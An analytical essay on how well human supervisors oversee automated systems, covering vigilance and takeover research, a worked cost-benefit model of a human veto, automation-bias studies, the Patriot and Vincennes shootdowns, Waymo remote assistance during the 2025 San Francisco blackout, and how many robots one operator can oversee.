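The project tested solo periods of 150 minutes in flight simulators. Pilots reported boredom throughout, 80 percent of the crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. The comfortable workload contributed to these problems. A colleague in the next seat might have noticed them. An older simulator study found that pilots took 90 seconds on average to realize that a colleague was subtly incapacitated, and the researchers found no device that could match a person at this. Eye trackers can measure drooping eyelids,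 but they may not work reliably with sunglasses or in changing light.

A sleeping pilot is a poor backup. Grogginess after waking, called *sleep inertia*, can last up to 35 minutes. Current European guidance allows a pilot to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then requires a 20-minute recovery before the pilot takes control, but few crews would wait that long in an emergency. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person without oxygen has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask within that time.

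Crews who faced an engine fire after a solo period handled it as well as other crews. This gives the manufacturers' case limited support, because few crews took part and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. In another test, a pilot flying alone during a medical emergency chose the wrong diversion airport. The two pilots corrected the mistake together after the second pilot returned.

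The study doesn't prove that solo cruising is dangerous. Rutten and colleagues did not have full details of the systems manufacturers plan to install, and better systems could change the result. But in aviation, whoever wants to remove the second person must prove that doing so is safe. Uber removed its second operator without a comparable test, even though its software, unlike an airliner's autopilot, was experimental.

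### What the remedies can do

Limits on working hours reduce sleep loss if people can sleep when they're off duty, but they do little for the other problems. After the Tempe crash, Uber limited operators to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, but the operator in the crash had been at the wheel for less than one hour. A limit meant to prevent the vigilance decrement would have to be shorter than 15 minutes, because at least half of the decline has happened by then.

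Breaks and rotation work better for that purpose. In Mackworth's experiments, half an hour's rest or even a telephone call restored performance, while urging people to pay attention did nothing. Klein and Feltmate describe a later version of the clock test in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. But somebody else has to watch during the break, and rotation repeats the takeover problem on a small scale. Even with half-hour turns, two people would hand over 15 times in an eight-hour shift, and each time the incoming person would have to learn what had been happening. Airline crews in the European study had trouble working as a team again after one pilot had been away, and they had no set procedure for the briefing.

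Monitoring the operator's attention can catch the behavior that preceded the Tempe crash. Uber's later cameras alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. They would very probably have caught someone who looked at a phone for a third of the trip. Cheaper checks are easier to defeat. Mukherjee and colleagues cite interviews with 103 Tesla users, some of whom said they could easily get around the car's check for hands on the wheel. Even a good camera shows only where the eyes point, so it would not have flagged Endsley and Kiris's volunteers, who were looking at the right screen.

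**Planted test events** are signals that designers insert to keep people alert. Airport scanners do this by adding images of weapons to pictures of real bags. This makes sense because people miss more of what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 in 100 did (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). The National Academies report that people trained with frequent signals keep doing better after the signals become rare.

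However, operators who are more willing to report signals usually raise more false alarms. A false alarm usually does little harm with the radar-hunting drone, but it could make a ship's crew stop the gun as a real missile arrives. Planting events on a live weapon could also lead an operator to mistake a real emergency for a test. Designers could limit planted events to training periods, or reveal each one as soon as the operator responds, but neither precaution has a track record like that of airport screening.

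Another approach is to give the task back to the human periodically. In a 1996 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy, volunteers flew a simulator while software monitored the engine gauges. They noticed few of the software's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some volunteers then monitored the gauges themselves for ten minutes. When the software resumed, this group caught significantly more of its failures than people who had never taken over. In a car or an aircraft, regular manual periods would also maintain skill, which a camera can't do. But these periods carry the ordinary risks of human driving, and they don't suit a machine that is much better than its supervisor at the task.

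### Whether to remove the supervisor

Human supervisors get tired and bored, look away, and drive badly for half a minute when they take over, but they may still prevent some accidents. Suppose a car's software makes 10 dangerous mistakes in a million miles and the person in the seat corrects 4 of them. Removing that person would raise the number of dangerous outcomes from 6 to 10, even though they miss most of the mistakes.

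Removing the supervisor makes sense if the software alone has fewer than 6 accidents. This could happen if the supervisor causes accidents by intervening wrongly, or if engineers design the machine differently because they can't rely on a person to step in. The Tempe crash suggests that the second effect can be large. Uber's software delayed braking partly because an operator was there to act instead. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, and in its simulation the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. Uber also brought back the second operator, so it did not treat better software as a reason to reduce supervision.

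Waymo's crash record is the best evidence for removing the human supervisor, since its cars have no backup driver, only remote assistants who respond to requests from the cars. Supporters of unsupervised weapons have no comparable record. Few outsiders see how often these weapons pick the wrong target, and opposing forces try to make them fail.

The evidence on human limits may instead support giving supervisors more of the work. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, people who kept part of the decision coped better when the program failed, and the volunteers who took back the engine gauges became better at monitoring. Both results support Cowen and Williams's preference for requiring a supervisor's approval over allowing a veto when there is time. But an operator who approves hundreds of actions can start doing so without thinking, and one who supervises too many machines will run out of time.

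More work doesn't always help, even for someone supervising only one machine. In some experiments covered by the National Academies' review, people monitoring as many as 36 sources for hours showed little or no decline in performance, though they missed signals throughout. In another, performance began to decline almost at once when people watched three displays instead of one. Raising the mental demands of a task helped only up to a fairly low level, after which performance got worse again.

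The kind of work probably matters more than the amount. Bainbridge observed that plants often made operators write down readings regularly to keep them attentive, and that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A drone operator who fills in a log every ten minutes is busier but may know no more about the area below. Choosing the next area to search, or checking whether people have moved into it, at least requires the operator to look at what would justify calling off an attack.

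## Whether human supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

A rested, attentive operator can still approve a mistake, even when a radar-hunting drone sends a clear picture over a working link and the operator has a full minute to study it. The operator and the drone together can make fewer mistakes than either would alone only if the operator refuses the drone's proposed actions more often when they are wrong than when they are right. Even then, refusing good actions may do more harm than catching the errors prevents.

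### The arithmetic of a veto

Take a machine that makes one error in every 1,000 actions. Its supervisor catches half of the errors and wrongly stops 1 percent of the correct actions. These figures are invented, and fairly kind to the supervisor. Over 100,000 actions they give:

| | Machine wrong | Machine right |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor stops the action | 50 | 999 |
| Supervisor lets it go ahead | 50 | 98,901 |

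The supervisor halved the number of errors but stopped about 20 correct actions for each error caught. False stops far outnumbered caught errors because almost all the actions the supervisor reviewed were correct.

Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors the supervisor catches and *f* the share of correct actions the supervisor wrongly stops. If an error does harm *H* and stopping a good action costs *C*, the veto is worth having when

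*ecH* > (1 − *e*)*fC*, which rearranges to *H* ÷ *C* > (1 − *e*)*f* ÷ *ec*.

With the figures above, a human veto is worth having only if an error is at least about 20 times as bad as a wrongly stopped action, before counting the supervisor's wages. A drone attack on a parked radar easily meets that threshold. Wrongly stopping the strike means another pass or a missed opportunity, while a wrong strike may kill a family and can't be undone. The veto would still be worth having if the operator caught only one error in 20.

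A taxi choosing between two open lanes fails the test, because the wrong lane and a needless stop each delay the passenger by about a minute. A ship's gun may also fail it, because failing to fire at a real missile can kill as many people as firing at an airliner. Missing 20 real missiles to save one airliner could therefore kill far more people than it saves.

The result moves a lot when the assumptions change:

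| Assumption changed | Good actions stopped per error caught |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Machine errs once in 100 actions | 2 |
| Machine errs once in 10,000 actions | 200 |
| Supervisor catches 90 percent of errors | 11 |
| Supervisor wrongly stops only 0.1 percent of correct actions | 2 |

So as the machine improves, the same supervisor wrongly stops more good actions for each error caught. Reducing false stops also helps more here than catching more errors, so telling the supervisor to be more suspicious is poor advice. In signal detection theory, this supervisor's sensitivity (*d′*) is about 2.3. At that sensitivity, a supervisor who intervened readily enough to catch 84 percent of errors would wrongly stop about 9 percent of good actions, or roughly 110 for each error caught.

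Catching one error may also lead engineers to a fault that the whole fleet shares, a benefit the formula leaves out. But someone has to distinguish the supervisor's correct refusal from the 20 mistaken ones.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Researchers have measured this directly for other kinds of work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment reported how well people and the AI did alone and together.

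On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Where people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

One of the pooled studies used the same setup for different tasks, and its results show the split clearly:

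| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to having a human in the loop. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, which weakens the case for the many proposals to improve oversight by adding explanations to the screen.

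A machine that performs better than humans may still need a supervisor. Accuracy scores usually count every mistake the same. By that measure, the veto in the first table also fails, because it lowers the share of correct outcomes from 99.9 percent to just under 99. But it may be the right choice if the 50 errors it prevents would have killed people and the 999 false stops each cause a delay of a few minutes.

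The AI in these experiments is also several years old. Newer models beat people at more tasks, so adding a person would lower average performance on more of them. Dividing the work between people and AI may be the better remedy. Only three of the experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, and the results leaned toward a gain but were too few to establish one. On the drone, the software might handle the radar match while the operator checks only whether there are people nearby.

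### When people give way to the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It leads people to miss problems the machine doesn't flag and to act on its wrong recommendations. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest test in a military setting, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a partly or fully obscured picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practiced five times with feedback, then judged ten more pictures with seven or ten seconds for each.

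After each answer, most participants received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. They were told that the adviser was either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. If the advice was right and wrong equally often, it would have contradicted them in about half the rounds, so they may have switched in up to 46 percent of those. They switched more often for the human than for the AI when the adviser had been extensively tested, and more often for the AI when the adviser was still in testing.

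People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow it. The estimated chance of switching to match the AI was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, peaked at 25 percent for those with a modest amount, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. A short introductory course for operators might therefore do more harm than good, though the differences are small and the survey did not test any training.

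The experiment measured how often people changed their answers, whether the change corrected a mistake or introduced one, so it did not measure how often they caught errors. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing.

Soldiers may do better than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who took the same test. The cadets, tested in May 2025, were less prone to misplaced trust. West Point teaches its students about AI and decisions in combat, which could explain the result, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and they took the test about two years or more after the public did, when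 chatbots had become far more familiar. The experimenters also scripted the advice, so neither group was supervising a real AI model.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. In the arithmetic above, a better machine made the same supervisor less useful. If Lyell and Coiera are right, the supervisor also gets worse as the machine improves, because *c* falls as *e* does.

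### Patriot, 2003: trusting a wrong classification

On the night of March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found a chain of failures.

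Patriot's software classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered such missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have, and they were broad enough to fit a jet descending toward an airfield. The Tornado's transponder should have answered a radio query with a coded signal identifying the jet as friendly, but the transponder was not working, probably because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit.

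The soldiers checked by querying the aircraft, and fired when they got no reply. But the software had already used the missing reply as one of its reasons for classifying the jet as a missile, so the soldiers were repeating part of its test. Both checks failed because the jet's transponder wasn't working.

Almost nothing else could have corrected the crew's mistake. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system, not recognizing false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed. American investigators found that the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed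 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after two batteries mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile. The news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers broke the standard launch procedures, though the published summary of the inquiry did not explain how. This second case is weaker evidence of too much trust in software, because the soldiers' failure to follow procedure may have mattered as much.

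The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and found that the system used a largely automatic protocol suited to heavy missile attacks. In the 30 days of fighting, Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

The veto calculation supports that advice. Patriot fired at nine enemy missiles and, in two incidents, at friendly aircraft, so two of its 11 targets were wrong, a far worse rate than one in 1,000. If an extra check again caught 50 percent of wrong shots and stopped 1 percent of good ones, it would prevent about 11 wrong shots for every good shot it stopped. Eleven targets are too few to give a reliable error rate, and a soldier with one minute to decide might wrongly stop far more than 1 percent of good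 shots. Still, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, much as trucks outnumbered radars for the drone at the edge of a town.

### Vincennes, 1988: misreading correct data

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made nearly the reverse mistake on July 3, 1988, when they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system had tracked the airliner accurately throughout. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compares the system's recordings with what the crew reported.

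The airliner took off from an airport that Iranian fighters also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor on the ship queried the plane's identity, but as it flew on, he left part of his equipment set to the area of the airport. His display showed a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground there, and he reported the airliner as an F-14 fighter.

In the last minute or so, another sailor repeatedly announced that the aircraft was descending toward the ship and speeding up. The recordings show that it was climbing the whole time. The officer in charge of air defense could have seen this on his console, but he passed the report to the captain without looking. The captain was mainly occupied with the gunboats, and his large screen did not show altitude. He had less than four minutes between learning of the threat and deciding to fire.

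Navy medical experts who advised the investigators used the term "scenario fulfillment" to describe how someone already sure of a threat may unconsciously distort conflicting information until it fits.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. The head of US Central Command, General George Crist, thought the last report might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield without answering warnings. The lead investigator thought the captain might have held fire if he had relied only on Aegis.

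Kahn and colleagues present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected its answer. The official account does not support this. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that identification was still a human judgment. Aegis supplied the altitude, speed and codes, and the crew drew the wrong conclusion from them. The case is therefore poor evidence that automatic firing would have spared the airliner. Whether Aegis fired would have depended on the rules the crew had entered, and an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship might have met them.

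The Vincennes also had a second human check. The captain told the admiral commanding the task force that he intended to fire at an F-14, and the admiral agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. But the admiral had no usable live data from the ship, so he relied on the same mistaken report from the crew as the captain did.

Telling crews to trust their equipment more might have saved the airliner, but it would have made the Patriot problem worse. Neither disaster shows how often supervisors catch errors, because the military investigates mistaken shots and seldom hears about shots that operators rightly refused to take.

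### The claim of 20-second approvals

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that Israeli officers had approved bombing targets in Gaza, whom a system called Lavender had marked as suspected militants, after checking each one for about 20 seconds. One of his unnamed sources called the human role a "rubber stamp" and said officers checked only that the target was male, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). Fortune (2024) summarized other claims from the sources, including that Lavender listed up to 37,000 people and that officers knew it was only 90 percent accurate. Fortune could not verify the accounts.

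The Israeli military denies this. It told the Guardian that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and says analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. They point to later reporting that Lavender's use reflected how much certainty Israeli commanders required before a strike.

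Both sides could be right on one point, since the military cites its directives, the sources describe how they themselves worked, and people under pressure may not follow directives. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* lists reasons why a review might become hurried, including automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce targets. These reasons don't show that hasty checks happened, and the public evidence comes from anonymous officers and from the military, which has an interest in the answer. Records of how long each review took and how many targets officers refused could settle the question.

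If the sources are right, what officers checked is a bigger problem than how little time they spent. If the 90 percent accuracy figure applied evenly to a list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 of them would be wrong. Confirming that a target is male would catch only the cases where Lavender had picked out a woman, so a civilian man would pass even a much longer check of this kind.

### A wrong answer about a school bus

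On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was in the car and there was no crash. This account comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which does not yet give a probable cause.

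The car was acting correctly when it asked a human assistant, whose answer led it to commit a violation. The assistant worked in the United States, so Senator Markey's demand that assistants work there would not have prevented this mistake. Five human drivers also passed the bus, some of them before the assistant replied.

Assistants were not the only cause of Austin's problem. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reports at least 19 cases in Austin of Waymo cars breaking the law around school buses. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) attributes earlier incidents, in which cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on, partly to a software fault. Waymo updated the software in November 2025, before the January incident. Nobody has published how many questions about school buses the assistants answered correctly, so one wrong answer does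 not show whether they help on balance.

The question still seems poorly designed. Waiting behind a bus for another minute only delays the car, while passing may hit a child, so a single "No" should not be enough to let the car pass. The car could ask a second assistant without revealing the first answer, or wait until the stop arms fold in.

### What makes a check informative

A check is informative if the person refuses more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right. The supervisor in the first table stops 50 percent of errors and 1 percent of correct actions, so an error is 50 times as likely as a correct action to be refused. Someone who refused 1 percent of actions at random would log about as many refusals, but would stop 999 correct actions for each error caught. A record of refusals is therefore weak evidence that a supervisor is useful.

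Supervisors most need independent evidence to catch the machine's mistakes. The Patriot crew and the admiral had little or none. An officer who checks only that a target is male has the same problem, as does a drone operator who sees only the cropped picture that the software matched. A second sensor, a recent surveillance photograph or a call to air traffic control can help because each could fail for different reasons than the software does. Designers can also protect the operator's own judgment by asking for it before showing the machine's answer, as Horowitz and Kahn did in their experiment, though this takes extra seconds.

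The operator also needs time to use that evidence. How much depends on the threat, as with air defense, but more time has little value by itself. An operator with misleading information may be as wrong after an hour as after ten seconds. Waiting helps when new information is likely to arrive, such as a change in the Tornado's course.

**Authority to refuse** has to be protected even when most refusals are mistaken, as about 95 percent are in the example, because the veto may still be well worth having. If a commander judges operators by how often their refusals turn out wrong, they will soon approve everything. It would be fairer to judge each refusal by the evidence available at the time, and to let operators refuse because the situation is unclear, without having to prove that the machine is wrong.

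Supervisors can get feedback on past errors most easily with taxis. A company can replay each assistant's answer alongside what happened next, so within a day the assistant in Michigan could have seen the bus with its arms out. Feedback is much harder to get with weapons, because a military may record a destroyed truck as a success when nobody went to look, and a target that an operator refused drives away without anyone learning what it was. Militaries can partly make up for this with exercises in which the instructors know the right answers. The false alarms in those exercises should come from the machine's real mistakes, such as targeting a friendly jet with a dead transponder as it descends toward its own airfield.

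## What supervision costs and how many machines one person can oversee

Giving supervisors independent evidence, time to study it and feedback costs money for every machine that needs supervision. Armies and taxi companies therefore want each supervisor to oversee as many machines as possible. The limit depends mostly on how often the machines need help and how long each answer takes, but averages of these are a poor guide when many machines need help at once.

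### What each side pays for

The main costs of supervision are wages and training. A week has 168 hours, so one post staffed round the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sick leave. DARPA has described at least one operator per vehicle as the usual practice for military uncrewed aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for supervising teams of machines. At that rate, keeping a single drone in the air all week takes more than four full-time operators.

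Supervision also uses limited radio capacity, because each machine has to send enough video for a person to judge the scene. Approval takes time as well. A radar-hunting drone that circles for two minutes waiting for an answer burns fuel and gives the radar crew time to drive off.

Autonomy shifts spending from the operator to the machine, which needs sensors and computers good enough to work without one. Engineers also have to test the machine, and somebody has to pay for the accidents a supervisor would have prevented. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) gives a rough idea of the hardware costs. The cheapest drone in the swarm cost about $750, while the robots that could map and explore the inside of a building cost between $2,700 and $3,900.

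A company pays wages every year, but it pays for most software development once and can spread that cost over the whole fleet. Suppose a remote worker costs $60,000 a year, an invented figure. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 workers, or $252,000 a year. A $50 million software improvement that removes 100 posts recovers its cost in about two years, but one that removes ten posts takes about twenty. A larger fleet therefore strengthens the financial case for replacing supervisors, but it also means that a fault in the new software can affect more machines.

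### Deriving fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can effectively oversee at once. The usual formula comes from the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who published it in 2003. Let *N*, the neglect time, be how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. Let *I*, the interaction time, be how long a person spends on it each time. After dealing with one drone, an operator has *N* minutes before it needs attention again, which is enough to deal with *N* ÷ *I* others. Counting the original drone as well gives

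fan-out = *N* ÷ *I* + 1.

If a search drone can fly alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can oversee six of them.

Measured fan-out, the number of robots one person can oversee at once, is often small. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a search-and-rescue experiment in which fan-out was 1.66 for a robot that could not plan and 2.30 for one that could. The robot therefore took up about 60 percent of a person's time without planning and 43 percent with it. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Olsen and another colleague found the benefit of adding simulated robots leveled off at about eight, though they thought the number depended heavily on the task.

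The formula assumes that the drones need help one at a time and that the operator notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, dropped both assumptions. A drone may have to wait while the operator deals with another one. It may also wait because the operator has not realized that it needs anything. Both delays belong in the denominator:

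fan-out = *N* ÷ (*I* + time in the queue + time to notice) + 1.

If the drones in the example spend 40 seconds in the queue and the operator takes 20 seconds to notice each problem, fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, including these delays cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators were slow to notice problems. This slowness still reduced capacity by 36 percent when the drones were highly automated and acted unless the operator objected, an arrangement that should shorten the queue. Moving a person from in the loop to on the loop therefore frees up less attention than the simple formula predicts.

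Even the corrected formulas may overestimate how many machines one operator can oversee. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a dissertation, argues that neglect time doesn't separate what a robot can do from what its operator happens to do. An operator who forgets about a drone for ten minutes can make it look more independent than it is.

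Fan-out also changes during a shift, because machines break down, join and leave. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewer had to report its color. Adding or removing a few drones between clips made no consistent difference to accuracy. When the number jumped by eight, people were less accurate than they were at the same swarm size without a jump. The task is artificial because, as Hunt and colleagues point out, real software could flag a missing drone. But the result suggests that an operator who can manage a steady 20 machines may not be able to cope if all 20 arrive at once.

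### One commander and more than 100 robots

DARPA's OFFSET program tested how many drones and ground robots one person could control in mock towns on US Army bases. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the team that Adams and colleagues studied fielded up to 139 drones and 44 ground robots, plus as many as 100 simulated vehicles. One commander directed them all from a separate room, wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team's test of whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

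An hour divided equally among 183 physical robots leaves about 20 seconds for each, so the commander mostly worked with groups. A typical order was to survey the outside of a building. Software chose suitable robots nearby, the robots planned their own routes, and a fresh drone could take over when another's battery ran low. In the formula's terms, the commander oversaw a handful of tasks with long neglect times.

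Adams and colleagues estimated commanders' workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Workload exceeded the overload threshold in 3.2 percent of 12,181 estimates, or about 32 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. In the Mobility Engineering article *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams said that the overloads were frequent but lasted only a few minutes at a time, and that the commanders still completed their missions.

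This is good evidence that one trained person can direct a large swarm, but the circumstances were favorable. The only two commanders had helped build the system and used it for several hours most weeks. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on orders. The 3.2 percent figure is also uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, and the noise meter malfunctioned on every shift they recorded.

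For weapons, a bigger limitation is that the robots identified enemies and civilians by reading printed tags, so no commander had to decide whether a man in a doorway was a fighter. Directing 100 robots around a town is much easier than reviewing 100 attacks, because the commander would have to judge each attack separately. If several armed drones found targets at once, the commander would run out of time as quickly as the air-defense operator facing six drones.

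### What Waymo's staffing implies

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The table shows what other ratios would require for the same fleet. The last column again assumes $60,000 per worker and uses Waymo's figure of 400,000 rides a week.

| Cars per person on duty | People on duty | Total staff | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 70 | 294 | $0.85 |
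| 5 | 600 | 2,520 | $7.27 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 4,200 | $12.12 |
| 1 | 3,000 | 12,600 | $36.35 |

The real costs differ because many of Waymo's assistants work abroad, and fewer people would be needed at night if the ratio counted only cars on the road. But going from 43 cars per person to five would probably still greatly affect the price of a ride.

Waymo's published figures put an upper limit on how much human help its cars get. With 70 people on duty at all times, staff work 11,760 hours a week, or at most 106 seconds for each of the 400,000 weekly rides. The true figure must be well below that, because staff who were always busy could not answer within seconds, and some of the 70 handle crashes and emergency crews. People therefore do little of the driving, although 106 seconds would be enough for several short answers per trip.

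The averages describe an ordinary week. On December 20, 2025, San Francisco had an extraordinary evening.

### The San Francisco blackout

A fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars stopped at intersections and in traffic lanes with their hazard lights blinking. The company eventually suspended service and resumed the next day.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* attributes the delays to a backlog of requests for confirmation. The company's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But a car sometimes asks an assistant to confirm that it should go, a precaution Waymo introduced when its fleet was small. With so many signals out, these requests arrived in a "concentrated spike", and some cars sat waiting for answers in streets that were already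 jammed.

At a hearing in March 2026, city officials reported that people had to retrieve stopped Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's legislative analysis *SB 1246* (2026). The mayor eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive.

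SFCTA says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That seems too high, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The committee's count of 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer is more plausible, since some cars presumably stopped more than once.

Waymo's explanation implies that at least some of its cars stayed connected during the blackout but remote staff were too busy. Outside experts had first suspected that the blackout had knocked out the mobile network and cut the cars off, similar to the lost link suspected in Wuhan. Waymo told the March hearing that the surge had also slowed answers on its emergency hotline. It declined to reveal its ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its cars had blocked traffic, or when it would have more capacity.

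### How the queue grows

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 20 assistants support 1,000 cars, and each assistant takes 30 seconds to answer a request. On an ordinary day each car drives for an hour between requests, so by the fan-out formula one assistant can support 121 cars, and 20 can support 2,420. If the blackout cuts the time between requests to 15 minutes, each assistant can support only 31 cars and the team only 620, which is 380 fewer than the fleet.

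Once every assistant is busy, the queue settles at the point where

average stop = (cars × time per answer ÷ assistants) − time between requests.

With these numbers, that is 25 minutes minus 15, or 10 minutes. Cars then spend 10 minutes of every 25 standing still, so about 400 of them are blocking something at any moment. All the inputs are invented because Waymo has not published the real ones.

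| Situation | Cars the team can support | Average stop | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2,420 | 30 seconds | 8 |
| Blackout | 620 | 10 minutes | 400 |
| Blackout, and each answer takes a minute | 320 | 35 minutes | 700 |
| Blackout, with 40 assistants | 1,240 | About 30 seconds | About 33 |
| Blackout, with half as many requests | 1,220 | About 30 seconds | About 18 |

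When requests became four times as frequent, the average stop became 20 times as long. The assistants are busy only about 41 percent of the time on the ordinary day, so a manager looking at the monthly average would conclude that the company had too many.

Halving the number of requests for human help works about as well as doubling the staff who answer them. Waymo chose to reduce requests by sending its cars more information about power cuts, so that they would cross dark intersections more decisively. This is cheaper than hiring and acts on the whole fleet at once. But it removes a human check that someone once thought worthwhile, and it only addresses blackouts. An earthquake or some other event could still make a thousand cars request help at the same time.

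The calculation may be too optimistic, because it treats the cars as independent. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noticed that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant clears a blocked car to proceed, it still can't move. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculates that the companies sort and assign requests badly when there are too many, which can cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. If so, an assistant should first answer a car whose departure would free ten others, or one that is blocking an ambulance. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a system to set such priorities.

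### From a ratio to a duty

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) tightened its regulations on April 28, 2026. Until then, it could only suspend or revoke the permit of a company that broke its rules. It can now also shrink a company's fleet, area or operating hours, or require a person in the car. Companies must now also report cars that get stuck. Since July 1, a 2024 law has required companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and to direct their cars away from an emergency zone within two minutes of an official request.

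State senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, originally required at least one remote worker for every three robotaxis. In May 2026 he relaxed this to one for every five, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations in *SB 1246* (2026). In June the Assembly Committee on Transportation recommended removing the ratio, and the legislature did so.

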